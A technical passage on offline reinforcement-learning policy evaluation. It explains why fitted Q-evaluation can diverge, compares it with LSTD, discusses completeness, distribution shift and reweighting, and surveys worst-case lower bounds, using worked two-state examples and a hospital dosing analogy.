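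The error and the gap are also measured at different states. The gap is the difference in value from the start, while the error is measured at test states taken from anywhere in the first 100 steps. Wang and colleagues call these "initial states" next to their results and explain where they come from in the appendix. Judging by the average sums, the test states on the four continuous tasks have values roughly 14 to 31 per cent higher than the starting states. If the errors at the start were smaller in the same proportion, Walker2d with policy 3 would just pass, and no other cell would change.

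Errors at individual states would also partly cancel out in the policy's overall value. This could bring the error below the gap in some of the six near misses, but it is unlikely to do so in the cells where the error is many times the gap.

### Why the test was an easy one

Half of the data behind every cell came from the target policy, as did at least a third of the data in the random experiments. Ignoring discounting, the coverage ratio $C_\pi$ was therefore at most about 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling would have worked on their data for this reason. By contrast, a hospital that wants to evaluate a new dosing rule has no records of patients treated under it.

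The features were also better than most evaluators could expect to have, because they came from a network trained on the same task by trial and error. An evaluator who could train such a network could try out the target policy instead.

The test may have put FQE at a disadvantage in one respect, though. Wang and colleagues fixed the features in advance to separate learning good features from evaluation. FQE can also train a whole neural network, which lets the features change along with the estimate, but their results don't show how well that version would have done.

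### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the same tasks and policies, but two groups have run similar tests of linear evaluation on fixed features.

In *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used four simulated control tasks in which the policy sees only camera images. Their data came from a policy that performed about a quarter as well as the target policy. They learned image features with two standard methods, CURL and SPR, then repeatedly applied the same kind of linear update as Wang and colleagues. On some tasks, the error grew exponentially.

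Chang and colleagues then took half of the data from the target policy, as in the 2021 experiment, but the estimates based on CURL and SPR features still diverged. They had also trained features to satisfy completeness, the condition that applying one value update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Estimates based on these features did not diverge and were about as accurate as those of FQE with a full neural network.

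These two methods also ranked policies better than the other estimators in the test. However, the four policies were far apart, with the three weaker ones at about 75, 50 and 10 per cent of the target policy's performance. Most pairs in the 2021 experiment were much closer.

Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, come closest to repeating the comparison with the value gap. They divided the squared error of each estimate by the squared difference between the target policy's value and a random policy's value. A score of 1 means the RMSE equals that difference. The standard of a gap twice the RMSE corresponds to a score of 0.25.

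The experiment used 13 datasets of 100,000 steps each. With features from a network trained by FQE, the linear estimates diverged on 10 of them, meaning that the score was 10 or more and the RMSE was at least three times the value gap. Only two datasets had a score below 0.25. This result is worse than it may seem, because a random policy should be the easiest to tell apart from a good one.

Pavse and colleagues also trained features with their own method, KROPE. It gives similar features to state-action pairs that have similar rewards and lead to similar situations under the target policy. With these features, the estimates diverged on only 3 of the 13 datasets, and scores were below 0.25 on 7.

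On the three datasets of purely random behaviour, KROPE scored 0.1 on Hopper, 0.5 on Walker and 1.0 on Cheetah. The Cheetah estimate did not diverge, but it was not useful, because it was no more accurate than assuming that the target policy was as bad as a random one.

Other recent work changes the estimator instead of the features. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, attribute FQE's instability to how its regression weights each record. They prove that the updates become stable again if the records are weighted to match the states and actions the target policy would visit, but the evaluator then has to estimate those weights. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tests an estimator of the whole distribution of returns on data from a TD3 policy that took a random action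 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the time. The estimator's advantage over the standard ones was clearest at 20 and 30 per cent.

FQE can also be accurate in practice. In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate robots that handle objects, fine-tuning a pretrained vision network during FQE. For each task they had 50 human demonstrations and 25 attempts by partly trained policies. On the set of tasks with the longest episodes, up to 520 steps, the error in the estimated return was 5.63 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent for the best learned simulator in the test.

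## Why can adding data from other policies make a value estimate worse?

When Wang and colleagues added records of random behaviour in the Gym experiments, estimates generally got worse. They kept all of the target policy's own data, and every added record was accurate. In ordinary regression, adding accurate records normally helps, provided the formula can fit the truth. But FQE fits its own previous estimates, so an error in one round becomes part of the data for the next.

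### One round of FQE

Suppose the features $\phi(s,a)$ are fixed, as in the Gym experiments, and the estimated Q-function is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyse, FQE works as follows:

1. Set all the weights to zero, so that every estimated value is zero.
2. For each record $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s'_i)$, look up the action that the target policy would take in $s'_i$. Add the recorded reward to the discounted current estimate for that next state and action. Call the sum $y_i$.
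3. Choose new weights so that the estimates for the recorded states and actions come as close as possible to the $y_i$ in squared error, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, then average the final estimates over the starting states.

If the formula fits perfectly, the estimate after $t$ rounds covers only the first $t$ rewards, so the evaluator can't stop after a few rounds.

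### How an error passes from one round to the next

Write $\phi_i$ for the features of the recorded state and action, and $\phi'_i$ for those of the next state with the target policy's action. With $N$ records, step 3 has the solution

$$\theta_t=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac1N\sum_i\phi_i\left(r_i+\gamma\,\phi_i'^\top\theta_{t-1}\right),\qquad \hat\Lambda=\frac1N\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top+\lambda I$$

Now assume realizability, meaning that some weights $\theta^*$ give the target policy's true Q-function exactly. The true values then satisfy

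$$r_i+\gamma\,\phi_i'^\top\theta^*=\phi_i^\top\theta^*+\zeta_i$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the luck in one record's reward and next state, which averages zero. Substituting this into the solution and writing $e_t=\theta_t-\theta^*$ for the error gives

$$e_t=\gamma L\,e_{t-1}+b,\qquad L=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac1N\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i'^\top,\qquad b=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\left(\frac1N\sum_i\phi_i\zeta_i-\lambda\theta^*\right)$$

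The term $b$ is the error of an ordinary regression, which comes from noise and the penalty. It becomes small with enough data and a weak penalty. The matrix $L$ appears because FQE fits its own estimates. Since the weights start at zero, the first error is $-\theta^*$, and after $T$ rounds the error is

$$e_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma L)^t\,b-(\gamma L)^T\theta^*$$

This is Lemma 4.1 of Wang and colleagues, except that they print a plus before the last term. The plus is inconsistent with weights that start at zero, but the sign doesn't affect how fast the error grows.

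If repeated multiplication by $\gamma L$ shrinks every vector to zero, the starting error disappears and the effect of $b$ stays bounded. If $\gamma L$ has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, an error in the corresponding direction grows geometrically. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove that linear FQE succeeds with enough data when all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and that the variance of its estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds when one is above 1. The variance grows this way even if the evaluator knows exactly how the features change from step to step and only the rewards are noisy.

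$L$ depends on the features, the states and actions in the records, and what the target policy would do next, but not on the rewards. An evaluator can therefore compute $\gamma L$ from the records and check whether FQE will diverge, without knowing any true value.

### A two-state example

State A has a single feature, equal to 1, and always leads to state B, whose feature is 2. The target policy then stays in B forever. The reward is −0.98 in A and 0.02 in B, and the discount factor is 0.99. B is therefore worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, and A is worth −0.98 + 0.99 × 2 = 1. Multiplying each feature by the single weight $\theta=1$ gives both values exactly. Every episode starts in A, so the target policy's value is 1.

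Other policies may quit in B, which ends the episode with no further reward. Quitting is worth 0 and has a feature of 0, so records of it don't affect the fit. Let $p$ be the share of the remaining data that comes from A. When the target policy's own data is weighted by discounting, $p$ is 0.01. A policy that quits half the time stays in B once per episode on average, so its data has $p=0.5$.

If the current weight is $\theta$, a record from A gives $y=-0.98+1.98\,\theta$ and a record from B gives $y=0.02+1.98\,\theta$. Without a penalty, the next weight is

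$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,(-0.98+1.98\,\theta)+2(1-p)(0.02+1.98\,\theta)}{p+4(1-p)}$$

and the error is multiplied in each round by

$$\gamma L=\frac{0.99\,(4-2p)}{4-3p}$$

If FQE used only records from A, it would multiply the error by 1.98, because it computes the estimate for A, $\theta$, from the estimate for B, $2\theta$. The multiplier would be 0.99 with only records from B. The actual multiplier is a weighted average of the two.

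On the target policy's own data, records from A are so rare that the multiplier is 0.9925 and the error shrinks. The error grows once $p$ exceeds about 0.039, which happens when data from the policy that quits half the time makes up just 6 per cent of the total.

If all the data comes from that policy, the multiplier is 1.188. The first estimate for A is −0.188, the tenth is −4.6, and the fiftieth is about −5,500. Suppose the evaluator compares the target policy with one that quits about once in 300 steps and is known to be worth 0.5. The target policy is worth twice as much, but its estimate is below 0.5 in every round, so the evaluator chooses the weaker policy.

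More data would not change this, because the calculation contains no noise. Jiang and Xie credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) with the general result that FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact regression and a single feature that fits the true values perfectly. Poor coverage is not the cause either, because at $p=0.5$ the coverage ratio $C_\pi$ is about 2, as in the Gym experiments that used data from weaker policies.

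Starting from a better guess doesn't solve the problem. If the weight starts at 2, the error is positive and keeps growing, so the target policy ranks first, but only because of where the evaluator started. Even an evaluator who started at the correct weight would not stay there. With 10,000 records and random reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first fit is off by about 0.0006. FQE reuses the same records in every round, so the noise doesn't average out, and after 50 rounds the error is typically about 18.

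A penalty on large weights can stop the growth, but no penalty strength would correct the estimate or lead the evaluator to choose the better policy. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the denominator, which brings the multiplier at $p=0.5$ below 1 if $\lambda$ is above 0.47. The estimate then settles at $-0.47/(\lambda-0.47)$, which is negative for every such $\lambda$ (−0.89 at $\lambda=1$, for example).

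Smaller updates slow the divergence but don't stop it. If the evaluator moves the weight a tenth of the way towards each new fit, the multiplier falls from 1.188 to 1.019, which is still above 1. Temporal-difference learning (TD) takes small steps like these, but with several features it can behave differently from FQE. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, 2025) shows that both methods solve the same linear equations iteratively but scale their steps differently, which is why TD can converge where FQE diverges.

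### The same example with LSTD

If FQE settles, it settles at weights that another round would leave unchanged. LSTD solves for those weights directly, with no rounds in which an error could grow. In the two-state example, its equation is

$$(0.04-1.02\,p)\,\theta=0.04-1.02\,p$$

The solution is $\theta=1$ for every $p$ except 0.04/1.02 (about 0.039), so LSTD gives the exact answer from the same records that make FQE diverge. At that value of $p$, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and any weight satisfies it. When $p$ is close to that value, LSTD divides by a number near zero, so a little noise in the rewards produces a large error.

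The table shows FQE's results without noise, and the standard deviation of LSTD's error with the same noise and 10,000 records as before.

| Share of records from A | FQE's multiplier | FQE's estimate for A after 100 rounds | LSTD's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9925 | 0.53 | 0.067 |
| 0.03 | 0.9976 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.04 | 1.0002 | −0.02 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.017 | −4.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.50 | 1.188 | −30 million | 0.0034 |

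Even on the target policy's own data, FQE needs 92 rounds before its estimate passes 0.5 and ranks the two policies correctly. LSTD, in contrast, is about 20 times more accurate at $p=0.5$ than at $p=0.01$. A record from B barely constrains $\theta$, because it compares $2\theta$ with $0.02+1.98\,\theta$, and these change almost equally as $\theta$ changes. An error of 0.1 in the reward therefore shifts the solution by 5, compared with only about 0.1 for the same error in a record from A.

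So the data from the other policy contains useful information, which LSTD can use and FQE can't. In the Gym experiments, however, random data also made LSTD worse. One likely reason is that with one feature there is only one value of $p$ to avoid, while with hundreds LSTD becomes unreliable whenever any eigenvalue of $\gamma L$ is close to 1. Each change in the data shifts all the eigenvalues.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that LSTD, when computed from exact averages rather than a finite sample, works if $I-\gamma L$ is invertible. This is a weaker requirement than FQE's, so LSTD can solve every linear problem that FQE can, and some others. They illustrate the difference with the same two states and features. LSTD fails there at one value of $p$ for each discount factor above 0.5, although they say it works for every $p$ and every discount factor.

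They also prove that if $I-\gamma L$ is not invertible, no method that uses only these averages can find the right answer, even with unlimited data, though the individual records may still contain it. In the two-state example, a single noise-free record from A gives $\theta=-0.98+1.98\,\theta$, whose only solution is $\theta=1$.

LSTD can also give bad estimates when the features can't represent the true values exactly. Suppose B is worth 2.1 instead of 2, and A is still worth 1. The weight $\theta=1$ then misses B's value by only 5 per cent. With unlimited data, LSTD's estimate for A is 1.03 at $p=0.01$ and 1.10 at $p=0.5$, but −0.48 at $p=0.038$. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) describes a similar two-state example by Kolter, in which the true values are 1 and 1.05. Some distribution of the data makes the solution arbitrarily bad, however small the error in the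 features.

### Why completeness prevents the growth

If the function class is complete, updating any value function in the class gives another function in the class, so with enough data the regression can reproduce each update exactly. The new error for a state and action is then $\gamma$ times the average of the old errors at the states and actions that follow. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the largest error after each round is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error before it. This holds for any mixture of policies in the data, as long as the data cover every direction of the feature space.

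The two-state example is not complete. Updating the zero function gives −0.98 for A and 0.02 for B, but the formula can only produce values for B that are twice those for A. The regression can't match both, and $p$ determines how closely it fits each. With a separate feature for each state, it could match both, and the error would shrink by at least 1 per cent per round in the long run, whatever the share of records from A, as long as the data included both states.

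More features are not always better. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer class can violate completeness more than a smaller one. Suppose all rewards are zero. A class that contains only the zero function is then complete and gives the correct estimate. Adding the feature with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness, because updating the function (1, 2) gives (1.98, 1.98), which is not a multiple of (1, 2). In ordinary regression, by contrast, a richer class can always fit the truth at least as well.

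This also helps explain why features from a trained value network did not keep FQE accurate in the Gym experiments. Training encourages the network to represent its own policy's value function well, but completeness concerns every weighted sum of the features, including many that resemble no policy's values. Wang and colleagues conclude that their features approximately satisfied realizability but apparently not completeness.

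*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows how to get completeness from a linear realizability assumption in problems with a fixed number of steps. The method needs whole trajectories, not just separate steps.

### How little distribution shift FQE tolerates

The errors also stay bounded if the data looks enough like what the target policy would produce one step later. Let $\Lambda$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the recorded states and actions, and $\overline\Lambda$ the same average one step later, with the target policy choosing the action. Wang and colleagues call the shift low if

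$$\overline\Lambda\preceq C\,\Lambda\qquad\text{with}\qquad C<\frac{1}{\gamma^2}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that in every direction of the features, the average squared value one step later is at most $C$ times the average squared value in the data. The data must also cover the starting states, but for those the ratio can be any finite number.

We can see why this works by measuring the error as its root mean square over the records. FQE computes the new estimates from the old ones at the next step, where the error can be at most $\sqrt C$ times as large as it is over the records. Discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, and the regression can't increase it. Apart from noise, one round therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma\sqrt C$, which is below 1 if $C<1/\gamma^2$.

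With a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must be below 1.0203, so the average square may rise by no more than about 2 per cent from one step to the next, even in the worst direction. With a discount factor of 0.9, it may rise by 23 per cent. Giving more weight to distant rewards therefore leaves much less room for data from other policies.

In the two-state example, the next state is always B, so $C=4/(4-3p)$. The low-shift condition holds only for $p$ below about 0.027, but FQE converges up to about 0.039. At $p=0.03$, neither completeness nor low shift holds, and the error still shrinks. FQE can therefore converge when both conditions fail, and the eigenvalues of $\gamma L$ determine exactly whether it does.

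The effect of extra data also depends on how the features change from step to step. If B's feature were half as large as A's instead of twice as large, records from A would multiply the error by 0.495, and adding more of them would make FQE converge faster.

### A simulation with 100 features

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 100 features and a discount factor of 0.99. They drew the features of each recorded state-action pair, and of the pair that followed it, independently from a normal distribution. They set the rewards so that a weighted sum of the features matched the true values exactly. The simulation had no noise, so almost all of the error came from the starting error being repeatedly multiplied by $\gamma L$.

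They ran 100 rounds of FQE on datasets of 100 and 200 records, with two weak penalties, and repeated each simulation 100 times. The average error grew exponentially in both cases, but much more slowly with 200 records. The size of the powers of $L$ grew at almost the same rate as the error, as the formula predicts.

Wang and colleagues say that both datasets cover the features well. This is more convincing for the dataset with 200 records than for the one with 100. The smaller dataset has only as many records as features, so some combinations of features hardly vary in it, and the regression divides by that small variation.

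Another difference from the two-state example is that enough records would stop the growth in the simulation. The current and next features are independent, so their average product approaches zero as the number of records grows, and $L$ approaches zero with it. In the two-state example, $L$ stays the same however much data the evaluator collects.

### Neural networks and actions that nobody recorded

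When FQE trains a whole neural network, the features change during the evaluation, so no fixed matrix $L$ describes the error. Most practitioners also don't run each regression to completion. They usually train the network in small steps towards values computed from a slowly updated copy of it, called the target network, as *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) does. The target network serves as the previous round's estimate, so errors can still pass from one round to the next.

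Real data often lacks some of the actions that the target policy would take, unlike the data in the two-state example. Suppose the new dosing rule would give a patient a dose that no doctor gave in that condition. Step 2 of FQE still requires a value for that dose, so the network estimates it from other doses. If that value is 10 points too high, the estimate one step earlier is 9.9 points too high, and the one before that is 9.8 points too high. The data has no outcomes for that dose in that condition, so no regression corrects the error directly.

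The guess can also rise as the estimates it affects rise. Suppose a patient's condition stays the same between steps, and the network's estimate for the unrecorded dose is always 2 per cent above its estimate for the recorded one. Each round then multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098, so it grows without limit.

This doesn't happen when an evaluator estimates the value of the behaviour policy itself, because the records also include the next action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used this in a one-step method for learning policies, which estimates the behaviour policy's Q-function and improves the policy once. They compared it with an iterative method that keeps re-evaluating the policy as it changes, and so needs values for actions the behaviour policy would rarely take.

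On data from a medium-quality Hopper policy, the one-step method scored 83.3 and the iterative one 54.2, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On random HalfCheetah data, the iterative method did better, scoring 16.3 against 6.9 for the one-step method. These scores measure the learned policies, so they are only indirect evidence about the value estimates, but they suggest the wide range of actions in random data can be an advantage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect evaluating new policies to work when the dataset is large and covers the states and actions well.

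They also describe a problem they call iterative error exploitation. A policy trained to maximise estimated values learns to choose actions that the estimates overrate, and later rounds spread those errors to other states. Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't cause this problem, but the evaluation may still be affected by it if the policy was trained on the same records.

### Reweighting the records

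In the two-state example, FQE diverges because records from A have too much weight in the regression. Weighting the records to match the target policy's visits, as van der Laan and Kallus propose, corrects this. If half of the records come from A, each record from A gets a weight of 0.02 and each record from B gets a weight of 1.98. The multiplier then falls from 1.188 back to 0.9925.

Exact weights based on the usual discount factor guarantee a multiplier of at most $\sqrt\gamma$, or 0.995 here, even without completeness. The proof requires a convex function class, meaning that any average of two functions in the class is also in it. Linear formulas satisfy this, but standard neural networks don't.

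Errors in the estimated weights matter more when the function class is far from complete. If the class is complete, the regression reproduces each update under any weights that cover the features, so wrong weights cause no lasting bias. Otherwise, the regression can't fit every update exactly, and the weights determine where its errors fall, as $p$ did in the example.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested FQE with exact weights on small artificial problems, and it stayed stable where unweighted FQE converged slowly or diverged. They then tested estimated weights on a version of CartPole, using 50 datasets of 25,000 steps each. Weighting reduced the average error in the target policy's estimated value from 6.000 to 5.148 and gave a more accurate estimate on 44 of the 50 datasets.

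This improvement was consistent but modest, and the test was fairly mild. The effective sample size after weighting was typically about 76 per cent of the original number of records, so most weights were not extreme. Both policies also gave every action some probability. Reweighting cannot correct for an action that the target policy would take if the records contain no example of it.

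## Is the failure a fault of the method or a limit on every method?

In the two-state example, FQE diverged on the same data that LSTD used to recover the exact answer, so the method was at fault. To prove that no method could do better, a theorist has to find two environments that produce the same or nearly the same data but in which the policies have different values.

### When the records lack an action

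Suppose every doctor in a hospital's records gave the standard dose, and 75 per cent of the patients survived. A new rule would give a higher dose that nobody has tried. The higher dose could raise survival to 85 per cent or lower it to 65 per cent.

Both worlds produce the same records because they differ only in what happens after a dose that the records lack. An estimator that ranks the new rule first is wrong in the second world, one that ranks it last is wrong in the first, and one that flips a coin is wrong half the time in both. Records of ten times as many patients would not help, because they would still lack that dose.

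No method can estimate survival at the missing dose without an assumption about that dose. For example, if the records contained two lower doses and survival changed linearly with dose, survival at those two doses would determine survival at the third. Realizability is an assumption of the same kind.

### A lock with 20 steps

Rare events cause nearly the same problem as missing ones. Suppose a lock has 20 steps, each a choice between left and right, and gives a reward of 1 at the end for one exact sequence and 0 otherwise. The target policy enters that sequence, while the comparison policy leaves the lock alone and receives a guaranteed 0.5. In a second version of the problem, the lock is broken and never gives a reward.

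There are $2^{20}$ sequences, or 1,048,576, so a million random episodes contain at least one success with a probability of

$$1-\left(1-2^{-20}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.61$$

In the other 39 per cent of datasets, every recorded reward is zero, as it would be with the broken lock. An evaluator who then prefers the certain 0.5 makes the wrong choice whenever the lock works. About 4.8 million episodes would raise the chance of a success to 99 per cent. With a 30-step lock, fewer than one in 1,000 datasets of a million episodes would contain a success.

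Data from a weak policy can be much better or much worse than random data here. A policy that makes each correct choice 90 per cent of the time opens the lock in 12 per cent of its episodes, while one that does so 40 per cent of the time opens it in about one episode in 91 million.

In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) use a similar lock to prove a limit for every behaviour policy. They make the correct action at each step the one that the behaviour policy chooses least often. With $A$ actions, the policy chooses it with probability at most $1/A$, so at most one episode in $A^H$ gets through $H$ steps. Uniformly random behaviour reaches this maximum, so no other behaviour policy does better in the worst case.

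The final reward in their lock is also random, so evaluation needs more data. Suppose the last step gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in one world and 0.3 in the other. With 20 two-way choices, their argument implies that an evaluator needs at least 19 million random episodes to get within 0.1 of the true value 95 per cent of the time.

### The concentrability coefficient

The lock is hard because random data rarely reaches its last steps. Theorists measure this with the *concentrability coefficient*, $C$. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) compute the coverage ratio $C_\pi$ from earlier separately for each step and define $C$ as the largest result. For the 20-step lock with random data, $C$ is $2^{20}$.

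In a tabular problem, where the evaluator can keep a separate average for each state and action, this coefficient, $C$, largely determines how much data the evaluator needs. Jia and colleagues explain why with two worlds that differ only in the reward at the worst-covered state, which is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The evaluator can't tell the worlds apart until that state appears in the data, which takes at least $C$ records on average. If $C$ is moderate, everything that matters will appear in the data often enough.

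### An exponential limit despite a perfect formula

Most real problems have too many states to average each one separately, so the evaluator needs a formula. In ordinary regression, a weighted sum of $d$ features is easy to learn if it fits the truth exactly and the data varies in every direction of the feature space. The formula then also predicts correctly for cases missing from the data.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that any method can need too many records to be practical when the sequence of decisions is long. This holds even if a weighted sum of the features exactly fits the Q-function of every policy and the data covers all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. In some problems that meet these conditions, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate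 a policy's value to within a constant error, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the number of decisions in the sequence.

With eight features and 20 steps, for example, their construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. The records contain only the ordinary states, with both actions taken equally often. The first action leads to the next step's special state, and the second leads to the same ordinary state at the next step. All recorded rewards are zero until the last step, where each is +1 or −1, with a mean of $r_0$.

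The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features for the first action. Because the value is a weighted sum of the features, the special state must be worth half the sum of four equal values, or twice each one. At the last step, it is worth $2r_0$. One step earlier, taking the first action in an ordinary state leads to the special state, so that action is worth $2r_0$ and the special state is worth $4r_0$. The special state's value keeps doubling with each earlier step, reaching $2^{20}r_0$ at the first of the 20 steps.

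The target policy starts in the first special state. Its value is 0 if $r_0=0$ and 1 if $r_0=2^{-20}$. The records differ only in the last reward, which is +1 in 50 per cent of cases when $r_0=0$ and in 50.00005 per cent when $r_0=2^{-20}$. Telling these apart takes about a trillion records of the last step. With a million, even an evaluator who knows the whole construction can estimate the mean reward only to within about 0.001, and the policy's value only to within about 1,000.

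FQE is unbiased on this problem when it works backwards from the last step, but its variance is enormous. The theorem shows that replacing it with another estimator wouldn't help.

However, the target policy goes straight through the special states, which never appear in the data even though the data covers every direction of the feature space. Its concentrability coefficient is therefore infinite. Without the formula, no amount of data would be enough to evaluate the policy, as with the untested dose. With the formula, evaluation is possible in principle, but only from a tiny difference in the last reward.

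### Would more data or better data help?

When discounted rewards continue forever, even unlimited data may not be enough to evaluate a policy. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) proved this using only two states in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*.

A problem of this kind is easy to construct. Let state A have a single feature of 0.99 and lead to state B without a reward. B has a feature of 1, and the target policy stays there, collecting an unknown reward $u$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, B is worth $100u$ and A is worth $99u$, so the weight $\theta=100u$ fits both exactly. If the records contain only A, all they reveal is

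$$0.99\,\theta=0+0.99\,\theta$$

which is true for every $\theta$.

Records of B would solve this problem immediately. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, raised the same objection to the earlier results because an evenly spread sample of all states and actions would solve their small examples. Zanette therefore let a helper choose the data in advance, knowing every problem that might occur but not which one will. The evaluator then learns the exact reward and transition probabilities for each chosen state-action pair, as if from infinitely many records.

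Some problems still require about $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ such pairs. With 11 features and a discount factor of 0.99, Zanette's bound is at least 5.7 million pairs. In ordinary regression with no noise, 11 well-chosen pairs would be enough.

The failure occurs because a record does not directly reveal the value of its state and action. If $\phi$ is the recorded pair's feature vector and $\phi'$ the next pair's, the reward gives information about the weights only in the direction $\phi-\gamma\phi'$. The next state can cancel the component of $\phi$ in the direction that the evaluator needs to learn about. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can't cancel that component if $\phi$ has full length and lies within about 8 degrees of the needed direction. But the helper doesn't know that direction in advance, and the number of cones this narrow needed to cover all possible directions grows exponentially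 with the number of features.

The problem is far easier for a learner who can experiment. In the related problem of finding the best policy, Zanette shows that a learner who chooses each trial after seeing the previous ones needs to try only $d+1$ policies. The learner finds the direction from the first $d$ trials and tests it with one more.

### When covering more states makes the problem harder

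These results left open whether realizability would be enough if the data covered all the relevant states well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved that it wouldn't. In the paper's construction, the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the evaluator knows that the true Q-function is one of two candidates.

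The policy's only meaningful choice is between two actions at the start. One has a known value. The other leads to a random state in a hidden group of intermediate states, and from there to a good outcome worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. Intermediate states outside the group lead to the bad outcome or to a third outcome whose reward never appears in the data. All intermediate states appear equally often in the data, whether or not they belong to the hidden group.

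| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the good outcome from inside the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from outside the group | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Good outcomes in the records | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third outcomes in the records | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Bad outcomes in the records | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of the first action | 3/8 | 3/8 |
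| Value of the second action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The values in the table omit a discount factor common to both actions. The better action differs between the two worlds, but the outcomes occur in the same proportions. The candidate Q-functions don't help find the hidden group, because the third outcome's reward (1/3 in the first world and 1 in the second) makes all intermediate states equally valuable within each world.

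Only intermediate states that appear more than once in the records can distinguish the two worlds. With $S$ states, any method needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records, no matter how short the list of candidate functions is. If a patient's state consists of 20 continuous measurements, the exact same state almost never recurs.

If the records contained only states from the hidden group, the evaluator could get the answer almost immediately from the share of good outcomes. The extra states make the problem hard, even though their records are accurate. So data from outside the target policy's path can hurt every method, not just FQE, if the evaluator can't tell which records to ignore.

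This dataset is rather artificial because no policy can reach those extra states. Foster and colleagues therefore proved a second version, in which a mixture of policies generates the data. In this version, the number of records any method needs grows as a power of the number of states, or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective length of the problem.

### Whole trajectories don't remove the limit

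The data in these constructions consist of separate steps. A hospital has each patient's whole history, and whole histories here would immediately show which intermediate states follow the second action. Foster and colleagues left open whether whole trajectories would make evaluation feasible, and Jia and colleagues found that in the worst case they do not.

Their data come from a single behaviour policy with two actions, and the concentrability coefficient grows only as $H^3$, where $H$ is the horizon. The evaluator again knows that the true Q-function is one of two candidates. The number of trajectories needed still grows exponentially with $H$.

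The difficulty comes from states that have the same value but different futures. If the candidate functions give two states the same value, and no state appears twice, the evaluator can do little more than treat the two as one state. The merged state's behaviour then depends on how often each original state occurs in the data rather than on how often the target policy visits it.

In Jia and colleagues' example, the target policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. But the candidate functions can't separate states 1 and 2, and the data contains far more of state 1. In a model that merges the two, the target policy therefore seems to remain in the merged state for a long time. With 20 steps, the model still has it there at the end of at least 3 per cent of episodes, although it is really always in state 3 after two steps. The behaviour policy stays in the merged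 state that long in only about one in a million episodes, so the data can hardly correct the mistake.

Seeing two consecutive steps would reveal this, because a patient would always be in state 3 after two of the target policy's actions. To prevent that, Jia and colleagues insert many extra steps between the original ones. In each extra step, one of the two actions replaces the state with a fresh draw from the data's own distribution. The behaviour policy almost always takes that action at least once, and later states then no longer depend on earlier ones. The target policy never takes it, so its value stays the same.

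The exponential limit for separate steps holds for errors of up to 1/15. The result for whole trajectories applies to a stricter target, because the permitted error is also divided by $16H$, which makes it about 0.0002 for $H = 20$ steps. This result therefore doesn't rule out using whole trajectories to tell apart two policies whose values differ by much more than that.

### What makes evaluation possible

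All these theorems concern the worst case. They prove that hard problems exist, not that a particular hospital or robot has one.

The last two constructions need random transitions. Foster and colleagues point out that if each state and action always leads to the same next state, realizability and a bounded concentrability coefficient are enough. The reason is that any estimated Q-function $\hat Q$ satisfies

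$$\hat V-V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\!\left[\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

With deterministic rewards and transitions, the evaluator can compute the expression in brackets, the *Bellman error*, for every record. The Bellman error of the true Q-function is zero everywhere. If the root mean square of the Bellman error over the records is $\epsilon$, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. So the evaluator can choose the function with the smallest Bellman error instead of repeatedly fitting previous estimates.

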